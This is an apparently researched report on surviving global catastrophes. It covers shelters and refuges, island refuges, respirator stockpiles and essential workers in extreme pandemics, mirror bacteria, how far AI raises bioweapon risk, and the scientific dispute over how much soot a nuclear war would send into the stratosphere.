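Testing will be difficult. One commenter pointed out to Horn that people carry bacteria into the shelter, so finding bacteria inside does not show whether the filters work. Patel and colleagues suggest exposing shelters to unusually dense clouds of test particles, or running tests for a long time, because ordinary instruments cannot detect one particle in billions. The commenter also worried about gaskets that leak around the filters, tears in the plastic, and spare batteries that fail after years in storage. Horn replied that he would call it a success even if only 70% of units worked in a crisis, as lifeboats don't save everyone either. That is a reasonable standard for thousands of household shelters, but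 in a project with a single refuge for a hundred people, everyone would depend on one unit.

### Who may come in, and when

A refuge that people enter only after an alarm can fail against a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear, because they may already be infected when they arrive. This is the main reason to keep refuges occupied all the time. But permanent staff need relief, and each crew change could let the infection in. A simplified model shows how this risk depends on the rules for changing crews.

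Suppose a pathogen spreads unnoticed for S days, after which the refuge admits nobody. New crews spend Q days in quarantine and changes happen every T days. A crew that begins quarantine on day x after the release goes in on day x + Q, and that is too early if x + Q is less than S. The dangerous days for starting quarantine therefore run from day 0 to day S − Q. If the release is equally likely at any point in the crew cycle, the chance that a change falls within those days is

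(S − Q) / T

as long as S is greater than Q and the answer is no more than 1. With S = 60, Q = 30 and T = 180, it is 30/180, or one in six. The model is pessimistic in assuming that every crew recruited after the release is infected, when few people would carry the pathogen in its first days. It is optimistic in assuming that quarantine never leaks and that the refuge shuts on the day the alarm sounds.

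Lengthening quarantine works better than lengthening tours. Raising the quarantine from 30 to 45 days halves the risk to one in twelve. Doubling tours to a full year does the same but would be far harder on the crew. A 60-day quarantine cuts the risk to zero, but it would mean paying a third more people than with no quarantine, since each would give 240 days for 180 days on duty. However, nobody knows in advance how long a pathogen will spread silently. If it did so for 200 days, a 30-day quarantine and six-month tours would give a 94% chance of infection.

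Several refuges can protect one another if they change crews on different days. If three refuges each have a 180-day cycle, with changes 60 days apart, a dangerous period of 30 days can catch at most one of them. If all three changed crews on the same day, the same period would catch them all one time in six. To catch all three with staggered changes, the period would have to last about 120 days, which means S of about 150.

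### When a refuge would make the difference

According to Beckstead, a refuge helps only if three conditions hold. A global catastrophe must happen, the people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then have some advantage that lets them help civilisation recover when the people outside couldn't do so alone. Most discussion is about the second condition, which is an engineering problem, but Beckstead thinks refuges would more often fail on the third. He sorted the catastrophes in the literature into six kinds to show why.

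| Kind | Examples | What a refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Overkill | Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-replicating nanotechnology | Nothing, because its residents would die too |
| Underkill | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people and supplies remain anyway |
| Lasting environmental damage | Climate change, gamma-ray bursts, supernovae | Little, because the damage outlasts the stay |
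| Sole survivors | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly everything, but such cases are hard to construct |
| Food crisis | Asteroid strikes, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Hardly any food, but perhaps isolation |
| Social collapse | A pandemic or world war far worse than any so far | Few people or skills, but perhaps coordination |

The case for refuges is strongest for catastrophes that would kill everyone outside them, and Beckstead could find only two candidates. The first is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon with a casing meant to produce long-lasting radioactive fallout. The cobalt has a half-life of 5.26 years, so its radiation would fall by only 12% in a year, and a refuge would need supplies for decades. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built such a bomb, and he thought it unlikely that one could spread its fallout evenly enough to kill everyone. The second,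 an engineered pandemic, is more plausible, but it would have to reach remote peoples. Someone determined enough might spray the pathogen over them from aircraft or use animals to carry it.

In a food crisis, the supplies in a refuge would be tiny beside the world's grain stores, livestock and fisheries. A refuge might still matter if hungry crowds or a demand for equal shares prevented anyone from getting enough to live on, because its secrecy could keep one group adequately fed. Beckstead notes that a well-defended survivalist community or an armed gang holding a grain elevator could do the same.

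Beckstead expects more than one person in 10,000 to survive a social collapse. Many would be farmers or hunters, and most houses, mines and stores would still be standing, so there would be many survivors besides Hanson's hunter-gatherers. A refuge might still help by keeping people, food, tools and skills in one place, under some kind of agreement, while everyone else is scattered. He considers this worth more study. Uncontacted peoples might also survive but never build an industrial society. If industry could emerge only with an unusual scientific culture, as the historian Joel Mokyr has argued, survivors who know that culture might contribute more to recovery than their numbers suggest.

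Beckstead concluded in 2015 that it was very doubtful that refuge residents would be the sole survivors of a catastrophe, and somewhat doubtful that they would be crucial after a famine or collapse. He guessed that money would do more good if spent on ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, general stocks of food and skills, or tests of emergency food production.

In the same issue of the journal *Futures*, Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra (2015) were more favourable. Their paper, *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, sets "surface independence" as the standard for an excellent refuge. Such a refuge would be underground, under water or in space, and cut off from whatever happened on the Earth's surface. If it could also make its own food, much of the objection about grain stores would not apply, because its residents would need neither the stocks nor sunlight.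 But it would be a far bigger project than Horn's tent, and most existing shelters have supplies for months or a year.

Zhang and Karpur describe a use for refuges that Beckstead's three conditions leave out. In the version of their appeal that Rethink Priorities published, a refuge could house scientists who develop medical countermeasures in relative safety while a pandemic continues outside. Such a refuge could be valuable even if billions of people survived, because it would help during the disaster. The other purposes they list are preserving humane values and preserving a nucleus of people and information for rebuilding. They recommend refuges against dangers other than agency risks, and so, like Beckstead, exclude hostile AI.

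Beckstead's treatment of unforeseen disasters looks weaker now than it did in 2015. Jebari had argued that refuges would protect against dangers nobody had imagined. Beckstead replied that since refuges suited almost none of the known dangers, they would probably suit few of the unknown ones. His list did not include the outdoor pathogen in the RAND study, which would blow into remote villages and over islands. The existing populations he counted as substitutes for a refuge would have no special protection from it, while people behind filters might survive. The damage could also last, and shelters would then only buy time to find a cure or another way to live outdoors. Beckstead also excluded combinations of disasters, but a refuge that had survived a nuclear war would be useful if an epidemic followed.

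### Submarines, uncontacted peoples and national shelters

Nuclear submarines come closest to the sealed refuges that Jebari wanted. Beckstead counted 59 in the US Navy in 2014, typically with crews of more than a hundred and able to stay under water for more than 90 days. But in the entry model, if every boat were on back-to-back 90-day patrols without quarantine precautions, two-thirds would visit port while a pathogen spread silently for 60 days. The remaining third, about 20 boats with some 2,000 people, would have sailed before the release and would have less than 30 days of their patrol left when the alarm was raised. Few of those aboard would have been women, because the US Navy was only preparing to put its first women on attack submarines when Beckstead wrote.

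Submarines could serve better as refuges with modest changes. A few could carry extra food, restock from a quarantined depot and have more women in their crews. They would still need ports, spare parts and eventually land to farm, so they could keep a few thousand people alive for only some months after a disaster.

The campaign group Survival International estimated in about 2014 that more than a hundred peoples were largely uncontacted. Most have had some contact, often violent, and "uncontacted" mainly means that they now avoid outsiders. They know how to live without industry, and Beckstead thought it would be very hard for any disaster of the kind refuges address to kill them all at once. But they lack resistance to common diseases, so one infected visitor could be as deadly to a small group as an engineered virus would be elsewhere. The incubation group of 2022 listed protecting them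 as a possible project. Keeping loggers, miners and missionaries away costs little compared with a bunker, and these peoples have a right to that protection whether or not it helps anyone else survive.

Switzerland has the largest system of shelters for ordinary citizens that Beckstead describes, with about 300,000 communal bunkers. They had room for all 7.6 million residents at the time and a million more, and held food and basic fuel for four and a half months. A 1978 law requires every new residential building to have a fallout shelter or its builder to pay a fee, and people who build single-family houses usually pay. This system would save many lives in a nuclear war, since fallout is most dangerous in the first days and weeks. It was not designed for an epidemic that spreads unnoticed, in which families would carry the infection in with them. The food would also run out long before the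 end of a sunless period lasting years.

### Islands

A whole country can also act as a refuge, and it already has farms, hospitals and millions of people. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa turned ships away and the territory recorded no deaths from influenza, while neighbouring Western Samoa, where an infected ship had docked, lost about a fifth of its people.

In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who study catastrophic risk in New Zealand, ranked 20 sovereign island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders. They scored each one on published data about its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland, and the other states were well behind. The ranking depends on which qualities Boyd and Wilson included and how they weighted them. They present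 it as a demonstration of a method, and note that it leaves out important matters, such as whether a country could keep its borders shut for years.

In the entry model, a country with daily international flights has a T of one day or less, so a pathogen that spread unnoticed for weeks would almost certainly arrive before the border closed. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, after COVID-19 had already arrived, and eliminated the virus by June because the authorities knew what they were looking for. Against a pathogen that spreads unnoticed, a small outlying island with one supply ship every few months might be safer than Australia.

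Islands would also have an advantage if sunlight were lost, because the surrounding ocean cools slowly and countries in the Southern Hemisphere are far from the most likely targets of a nuclear war. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes* (2023), Boyd and Wilson asked which islands could still feed their own people in a severe nuclear winter, then compared those islands on general measures of resilience. The strongest were Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. New Zealand exports so much food that it could lose much of its production and still feed everyone.

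Food still has to get from farms to cities, though, and a case study of New Zealand by the same researchers found that the country might fail for lack of fuel and machine parts. It has imported all its refined fuel since its only refinery closed in 2022, and it makes few of the components that its power stations, water systems and tractors need. Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, estimated that the country's stored diesel would last for weeks at normal rates of use and for months under strict rationing. Growing enough wheat to feed the population would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year in a normal climate, compared with 38.7 million for dairy farming, and a nuclear winter would raise both figures. Canola grown on a small additional area could supply that much biodiesel, but New Zealand would have to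 build the refinery while it could still import the parts.

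## Keeping essential workers at work through an extreme pandemic

An island that closes its border in time protects the people on it, and a sealed refuge protects its crew, but everyone else would depend on power stations, waterworks and food warehouses, which need staff. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes how a very deadly pandemic could bring a country down while most of its people were still healthy. The government tells everyone to stay at home, which works only as long as someone keeps delivering food, water, power and policing. If too many of those workers die, fall ill or refuse to come in, some households run out of supplies and go out to find more. They spread the virus further, more workers stay away, and public order breaks down.

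The breakdown of essential services could kill more people than the disease. A virus that killed one person in twenty worldwide would cause 400 million deaths. Gopal and colleagues say that 3 billion people would starve if the world lost the workers who make and distribute industrial fertiliser. That figure is for a case in which production stops everywhere and does not restart. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) cites a milder estimate for the first year, in which yields of the major crops fall by 15% to 37% without industrial farming.

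Vaccines would probably come too late to prevent this. COVID-19 vaccines took 586 days to reach a billion people, and the US government's target for the next pandemic is 130 days after scientists sequence the virus. The Omicron variant infected about half of Europe within 100 days.

### How many workers stay away

COVID-19 disrupted essential services without stopping them. Mulhall and colleagues report that a third of US water utilities ran short of staff, and that meat processing fell by 40% at its lowest point, because the virus spread easily in crowded plants where people shout over the noise. But the US farm workforce shrank by only 1.9%, and agricultural production by 2.6%.

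Ebola was much deadlier than COVID-19 and infected far fewer people. During the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, Liberia's rice harvest fell by 12%, and by up to 25% in the worst-hit districts, largely because people feared infection. An extreme pandemic would combine Ebola's fatality rate with the reach of COVID-19, which no modern pandemic has done. The US Department of Homeland Security's plan projects absences of up to 40%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. This is a planning figure, and nobody knows how many people would risk their lives to keep a pumping station running, which Gopal and colleagues list as an open question. They also expect that stories of workers who infected their families would keep others at home even if cases were falling.

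An essential service can fail even when its average absence rate is low. An electric utility could have 95% of its staff at work and still be unable to run the grid, because its control rooms depend on a few trained operators who sit close together, and one infection can send the whole shift into quarantine. If each of ten operators on a shift has a 1% chance of infection a day, the chance that at least one catches the disease within two weeks is 1 − 0.99^140, or 76%.

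### Who counts as essential

During COVID-19, executive orders in the United States classed about 55 million workers as essential. Gopal and colleagues propose a shorter list for an extreme pandemic, in three tiers:

- Primary essential workers supply food, water, power and law enforcement, or make the protective equipment. Society breaks down soon after they stop.
- Secondary essential workers make the spare parts and supplies that the primary services use up within weeks or months.
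- Life-saving workers, such as doctors and nurses, come last. Many patients would die without them, but most people would survive, which would not be true without water.

Putting hospital staff last will be hard for any government to defend in public. It may also backfire, since essential workers might be less willing to take risks if nobody could treat them.

Mulhall and colleagues used these tiers to estimate the smallest workforce that could keep the United States going for the first three months.

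| Work | People | Whom they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Food and farming | 5.7 million | Everyone except restaurant, shop and textile workers |
| Health care | 3.3 million | 20% |
| Telecommunications | 1.6 million | Half |
| Transport, warehousing and delivery | 790,000 | 20% |
| Facilities and building services | 680,000 | 10% |
| Energy | 660,000 | Half |
| Soldiers keeping order | 570,000 | 20% of the armed forces |
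| Emergency services | 370,000 | 20% |
| Other critical manufacturing | 180,000 | 10% |
| Water | 110,000 | Everyone |
| Chemicals | 54,000 | 20% |
| Protective equipment | 17,000 | Everyone |

These add up to about 14 million people. Without the health and emergency workers, the total is just over 10 million, or 3% of the population. Counting by individual job category instead gives 45 million. Mulhall and colleagues' central estimate is 27 million, with a 90% range of 14 to 48 million.

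The minimum looks too low in at least one row. With the shops shut, 790,000 workers would have to get supplies to 333 million people, or one worker for every 420 residents. Mulhall and colleagues acknowledge that distribution needs more study.

### What a respirator can do

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, gives each type of respirator an assigned protection factor, which is how many times it should reduce the airborne contaminants that a properly trained and fitted wearer breathes in. The factor is 10 for both a disposable N95 mask and an elastomeric half mask, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. A full-face elastomeric mask has a factor of 50. A powered respirator, which uses a battery-driven fan to push filtered air into a mask or hood, has a factor of 25 to 1,000 depending on the design.

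If an unprotected worker has a daily infection risk *d*, and a respirator cuts exposure by a factor *f*, the chance of infection over *n* days is roughly

1 − (1 − *d*/*f*)^*n*

An unprotected worker who faces a 1% risk of infection each day has a 97% chance of being infected within a year. Cutting exposure tenfold lowers that chance to 31%, and cutting it fiftyfold lowers it to 7%. In a workforce of 27 million, even 7% means 1.9 million infections. Services might keep running at that level if workers accepted the risk, but Gopal and colleagues think workers would need to believe their risk was negligible to keep working.

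The calculation assumes that the daily risk stays constant for a year, though real epidemics come in waves, and that the risk is proportional to the amount inhaled. It also assumes that workers always wear the respirator when exposed and are never infected at home, and these assumptions matter more. Suppose a worker wears a fiftyfold respirator for 90% of the exposure and takes it off for the rest, perhaps to eat with colleagues. The average exposure is then 0.1 + 0.9/50 of the unprotected level, a reduction of only 8.5-fold, and the risk over the year rises from 7% to 35%. With a thousandfold respirator it would still be 31%, so a safe place to eat would reduce the risk more than a better respirator. If the worker's family adds a risk of 0.1% a day, the risk over the year is 31% even if the respirator blocks everything at work.

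### The dispute over reusable masks

In *The Four Pillars* (2025), Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposes a defence based on protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection and medical countermeasures. He led biosecurity grant-making at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also helped fund the paper by Gopal and colleagues. Both plans give priority to essential workers but differ on what those workers should wear.

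Snyder-Beattie recommends elastomeric masks, and his estimates of their protection are far higher than the official ones. The last column below shows his prices multiplied by 33 million, the number of respirators that Mulhall and colleagues think 27 million workers would need, including spares. The N95 figure is based on each worker using one a day for a year.

| Type | OSHA's factor | Snyder-Beattie's estimate | Price each | Cost for the United States |
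|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable N95 | 10 | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $5–10 billion |
| Elastomeric half mask | 10 | 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 | $0.7–2.6 billion |
| Powered respirator | 25–1,000 | about 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $20–83 billion |
| Hazmat suit with its own air supply | 10,000 | about 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $66–330 billion |

Much of the gap comes from OSHA's allowance for ordinary working conditions. A worker passes the standard instrument test for a half mask if the air inside is at least 100 times cleaner than the air outside, a ratio called the fit factor, but OSHA then assumes the mask will make the air only 10 times cleaner in use. Snyder-Beattie's target is a fit factor above 100, and he assumes that people facing certain death would wear their masks as well as they could.

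Gopal and colleagues doubt that elastomeric masks would cut most users' exposure even tenfold. The masks need individual fit tests, which are impractical for tens of millions of people and often fail. Gopal and colleagues also cite a finding that more than 90% of people who wear tightly sealed masks for long periods get headaches or skin reactions. In tests with coronavirus particles, N95s blocked 57% to 86% of the particles when worn loosely and 79% to 90% when worn correctly, so at best they cut exposure tenfold.

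Gopal and colleagues have the better argument about fit, because even a motivated worker can't make a mask fit if it is the wrong shape for their face. They want a new powered respirator that more than 90% of people could wear without fit testing or training. It would remove at least 99.97% of infectious particles, cost about $200 and be comfortable enough for months of long shifts. But a government that waits for that device has nothing to hand out in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists reports that workers in risky settings prefer elastomeric masks to N95s, and that one elastomeric mask can last for thousands of shifts. Employers could also fit-test workers now, while there is time to replace masks that don't fit.

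If everyone wears a mask that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, the protection multiplies. When an infected worker's mask holds back 99% of the virus and a colleague's mask stops 99% of the rest, the colleague's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie thinks that might be enough to stop any disease that spreads from person to person through the air. This works only with newer elastomeric masks, because older ones let exhaled air out unfiltered.

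### What governments hold, and what a stockpile would cost

Mulhall and colleagues estimated how many suitable respirators the United States could distribute quickly. They estimated a range for each source and combined the ranges by random sampling. National, military and hospital stocks came to about 1.5 million, less than a twentieth of the 33 million needed. Adding manufacturers, shops and private workplaces raised the total to 7.1 million. About 4.8 million of these are reusable masks in private workplaces, where no health agency controls them.

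The estimates are more encouraging for the workers who make and distribute respirators and the power and telephone staff who support them. Together they would need only about 270,000 respirators, and national stocks hold around 440,000. A country could protect these workers first and use the respirators they produce to equip everyone else. But the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so stocks could fall short even for this group.

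Public figures for government stocks are several years old. The US Strategic National Stockpile, the federal emergency reserve, had about 540 million N95s in 2022. If 50 million essential workers each used one a day, these would last less than eleven days. The stockpile also bought 375,000 elastomeric masks in 2021 and gave away 96,000 to study how hospitals might use them. Many states have been getting rid of the supplies they bought in 2020 as they expire. In an updated study, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) still find US supply far short of what vital workers would need, and they expect the same of most other countries because China and the United States make most of the world's respirators.

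Thirty million elastomeric masks would cost $600 million to $1.2 billion at the Federation's price of $20 to $40 each. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could buy that many by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million, or under $17 each. He considers this achievable because some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for under $5. The masks often last ten years in storage and the filters five. The Federation estimates a running cost of about $3 per worker a year, or about $80 million a year for 27 million workers. It would have employers keep the masks at the workplace, which would also help meet Snyder-Beattie's goal of equipping most critical workers within 24 hours. If infections double every three days, a week's delay in delivery means five times as many infected people.

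### Cleaner air and living at work

Cleaning the air protects people who wear their masks badly or take them off to eat. The main US engineering standard for infection control in buildings, ASHRAE 241, was designed for diseases like COVID-19. Mulhall and colleagues think an extreme pandemic would require at least ten times as much clean air per person. Employers could run ventilation at full power, build filter units from household fans and furnace filters, or shine ultraviolet light across rooms above people's heads.

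Far-UVC lamps, which emit ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, can also treat the air around people. In a 2020 laboratory test that Mulhall and colleagues cite, Buonanno and colleagues exposed airborne droplets containing two common-cold coronaviruses to this light. They calculated that lamps within the legal exposure limit would inactivate 90% of airborne virus in about 8 minutes and 99.9% in about 25, which is equivalent to replacing the air about 17 times an hour. In a well-mixed room that already gets two air changes an hour, the lamps would cut exposure nearly tenfold, and adding a mask that cuts it tenfold would bring the total reduction close to a hundredfold. The lamps would help less on a meat-packing line, where workers may inhale a neighbour's breath before the light has inactivated the virus in it.

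Snyder-Beattie also suggests keeping a low concentration of triethylene glycol vapour in workplace air. The vapour appears to kill airborne microbes and to be safe to breathe, but he wants more studies of both. The chemical is used to process natural gas, and he says the United States makes enough each year to treat all its industrial floorspace continuously.

Workers protected by masks and lamps on the job can still be infected at home. During COVID-19, some crews lived on site for a month at a time to run water plants, the electricity grid and factories making materials for protective equipment. In some cases the relief crew quarantined at home before taking over. Mulhall and colleagues suggest housing more workers this way in hotels and trailers, with generous pay. They also warn that migrant farm workers in crowded employer housing suffered more infections and more preventable deaths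 during the same pandemic. If the quarantine failed, a dormitory would spread the disease faster than commuting. The crews who lived on site were small groups of specialists, and housing 5.7 million food workers would be far harder.

### Noticing the pandemic in time

Respirators help only if people know they need them. Gopal and colleagues also consider a "Stealth" pandemic, in which an infection causes few symptoms for years and then disables or kills. By the time anyone fell seriously ill, most essential workers might already be infected.

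They propose sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and travel hubs, and flagging any fragment that is rapidly becoming more common. This does not require knowing what to look for, since anything that spreads around the world has to grow in this way. Snyder-Beattie wants a system that raises the alarm at least a month before most people would have been infected. If infections double every three days, they take about a month to go from 0.1% of the world's population to nearly everyone, so the alarm would have to come when about 8 million people were infected. He thinks initial programmes could do this for less than about $100 million a year.

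Persuading people to act may be harder. Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected leaders would order costly precautions while no one was in hospital. They suggest recruiting respected scientists and doctors beforehand who could examine the evidence within days and explain it to the public. Even if that works, people would have to wear respirators for years, and many of them would not believe in the disease.

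### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules have a "handedness", like a left or right glove. Mirror bacteria, which don't exist, would be built from the opposite versions. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned against creating them. Some of the 38 signatories had spent years working towards the technology. The group argued that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that a sufficiently hardy strain could infect people, animals and plants and persist in the environment. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that building a mirror bacterium could become possible within 10 to 30 years.

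Such an organism would undermine much of the plan for essential workers. Filtering exhaled air gives no extra protection if the bacteria come from soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors. At the concentration assumed in the RAND shelter study, an outdoor worker with that level of protection would still inhale about 800 particles in an eight-hour shift. Homes would need filtered air too. Snyder-Beattie wants a guide that would let ordinary people seal and filter a building within two weeks using available materials. It is not known whether this is possible.

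Snyder-Beattie sees these measures as a way to buy time. But for the longer term, RAND's *Mirror Life*, which introduces a strategy RAND researchers published in July 2026, calls prevention the only reliable defence, because containment would be impossible once the knowledge to make a living mirror organism had spread. The researchers want the United States to work with other countries, including its competitors, to keep anyone from making one.

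The evidence is indirect because no one has observed a complete mirror organism. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from KZ24.news, says the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that mirror organisms could have catastrophic consequences. It says British government advisers were less certain, because the reversed structure that helps a bacterium evade the immune system might also make it worse at infecting normal cells. It also says specialists met in Singapore on 28 September 2026 to discuss the risks. The scientists behind the warning do not want to ban individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs.

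### How far AI raises the danger

AI could increase the number of people able to cause a pandemic deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in 2026 tested the question more directly. It gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About half could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the others finished the whole series, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. But only nine people finished the series, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and AI models have improved since. The trial also provides little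 evidence about how much AI could help trained biologists.

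## How a loss of sunlight would cut the world's food supply

A sunlight-reduction scenario is an event, such as a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, that dims sunlight for years and cuts harvests even in distant countries. Scientists have studied the nuclear case most. In the early 1980s Paul Crutzen and John Birks proposed that smoke from the fires of a global nuclear war would severely damage the environment. Toon and Turco then extended this work with colleagues and predicted worldwide cooling, or "nuclear winter", as they and Robock recount in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008).

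### From burning cities to failed harvests

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more by wrecking buildings. Where there is plenty to burn and the weather is right, the fires merge into a firestorm, and a column of hot air carries the smoke upward. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that wind speed determines whether a large fire becomes a firestorm or a moving front, which lifts smoke much less.

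How long smoke stays in the air depends on its height. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove soot within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has no rain and little vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which lifts the soot higher.

The soot shades the ground. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. The cooling could persist for decades after the smoke has cleared, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Rainfall patterns would change within two weeks. The smoke would also damage the ozone layer, letting in more ultraviolet light.

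Cold cuts harvests because crops grow more slowly and have a shorter season in which to ripen. Farmers measure a crop's progress in degree-days, the number of degrees by which each day's average temperature exceeds the minimum for growth, added up over the season. Suppose a maize variety grows only above 10 °C and needs 1,400 degree-days. In a summer averaging 20 °C, it ripens in 140 days. If the summer is 1.5 °C cooler, it needs 165 days. If the summer is 5 °C cooler, it needs 280 days, and frost would kill it before then in most temperate countries. Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019) reports a model in which 5 million tonnes of soot shortened the first year's growing season by up to 20 days in much of the Northern Hemisphere.

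### Eruptions and asteroid impacts

A large eruption dims the sun with droplets of sulphuric acid. These mostly reflect sunlight, so they don't warm up and rise as soot does. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) puts their lifetime in the stratosphere at one to two years. *Stratospheric Albedo Modification by Aerosol Injection* (2009) reports that the cooling after Tambora in 1815, Krakatau in 1883 and Pinatubo in 1991 lasted about one to three years. After Tambora, crops failed in New England and farmers sold livestock they could not feed. A supervolcano would release far more sulphur, and a long series of lava eruptions could keep replacing the droplets as they fell.

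An asteroid impact would throw up dust and sulphur and could start fires that add soot. Climate models of the impact that killed the dinosaurs suggest that it was too dark for photosynthesis for more than a year and that the cold lasted years longer. Nobody has observed a large impact, so these durations are much less certain than those for eruptions.

### How many people would go without food

ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues in *Nature Food*, which estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The study used a climate model to calculate 15 years of weather after a given mass of soot entered the stratosphere in May. A crop model used that weather to simulate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and a fishery model estimated the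 catch from changes in sea temperature and plankton growth. The researchers assumed that harvests of all other crops would fall by the average for those four.

| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
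| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Only the two largest India–Pakistan wars cause the 2 billion deaths in the headline figure. In the smallest, the world's main crops yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reaches 50% with 47 million tonnes of soot and about 90% with 150 million tonnes, which cools the world's farmland by as much as 14.8 °C. Fish could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish supply only about 0.5% of the calories people eat.

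The calculation in the last column assumes that every country stops exporting food, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and half of the grain that now feeds livestock goes to humans. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as its harvest can support and nothing to anyone else. The total population is 6.7 billion, the figure for 2010.

The toll in the smaller wars depends heavily on the assumption that trade stops. Xia and colleagues found that if trade stopped and harvests stayed normal, countries could feed only 94.8% of the world's people, leaving out about 350 million. That is more than the toll of 255 million in the smallest war, where people also eat some of the livestock feed. So closed borders may cause much of the toll in that case, and the cold little of it. Americans would even have 71% more calories available than in 2010, because they would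 get grain that is now exported or fed to animals.

If food were shared equally worldwide, households wasted none and people ate all the livestock grain, everyone could survive even with 47 million tonnes of soot. After the largest war, sharing would not be enough, and eating everything that households now waste would lower the death toll only from 5.3 billion to 5.1 billion.

The study leaves out adaptations such as cold-tolerant crops, greenhouses and resilient foods. It also leaves out fuel and fertiliser shortages, ultraviolet damage, radioactive fallout and killing frosts, which would make things worse. It is hard to say which set of omissions matters more, and that probably depends on how well governments still work.

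### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Xia and colleagues assumed how much soot would reach the stratosphere, so their study cannot show whether that much would get there, which is the main dispute about nuclear winter. In 2007, *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, by Robock, Toon and others, modelled a war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenal. In the model, sunlight heated the smoke and carried it into the high stratosphere, where it cooled the climate for years.

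A team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled the same war and found no nuclear winter. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner et al. (2018) simulated the fireball and the spread of the fire, then fed the results into a climate model. The simulated fires released about 4 million tonnes of soot, close to the other group's 5 million, but little of it stayed aloft. The temperature changes were short-lived and mostly around the Arctic.

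Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a lightly built-up area with far less to burn than the centre of a South Asian city. The team defended its work in *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019). A later study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, supports the idea that the climate effect depends mainly on how much fuel there is to burn. According to ZME Science, it found cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs burned dense city districts and little or none if they burned suburbs. The two groups may therefore disagree partly because they assumed different targets.

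Wildfires show that smoke can reach the stratosphere and stay there for months. Smoke from fires in British Columbia in August 2017 rose into the stratosphere and circled the globe, and satellites still detected some of it eight months later, as Yulsman reports in *Nuclear Winter Researcher*. But Xia and colleagues put the soot from such fires at no more than 0.02 million tonnes, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war they modelled. The Los Alamos group also considers its results consistent with large forest fires, so this evidence is unlikely to settle the matter.

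Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that researchers disagree largely according to where they work. University scientists mostly find severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, which benefit from a strong nuclear posture, mostly play it down. He may be right about the incentives, but the study that found cooling from dense cities came from Lawrence Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory. We also can't use researchers' motives to determine how high the smoke would rise.

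### The National Academies and the UN panel

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, and their committee reported in June 2025. It ran no models of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. Ross says it largely avoided judging which studies were more credible. Most existing studies found that a large mass of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but their findings differed on whether the soot would get there. The committee found the most uncertainty in how fires would behave and how societies would respond, and noted that uncertainty accumulates at every step from explosion to famine. It recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

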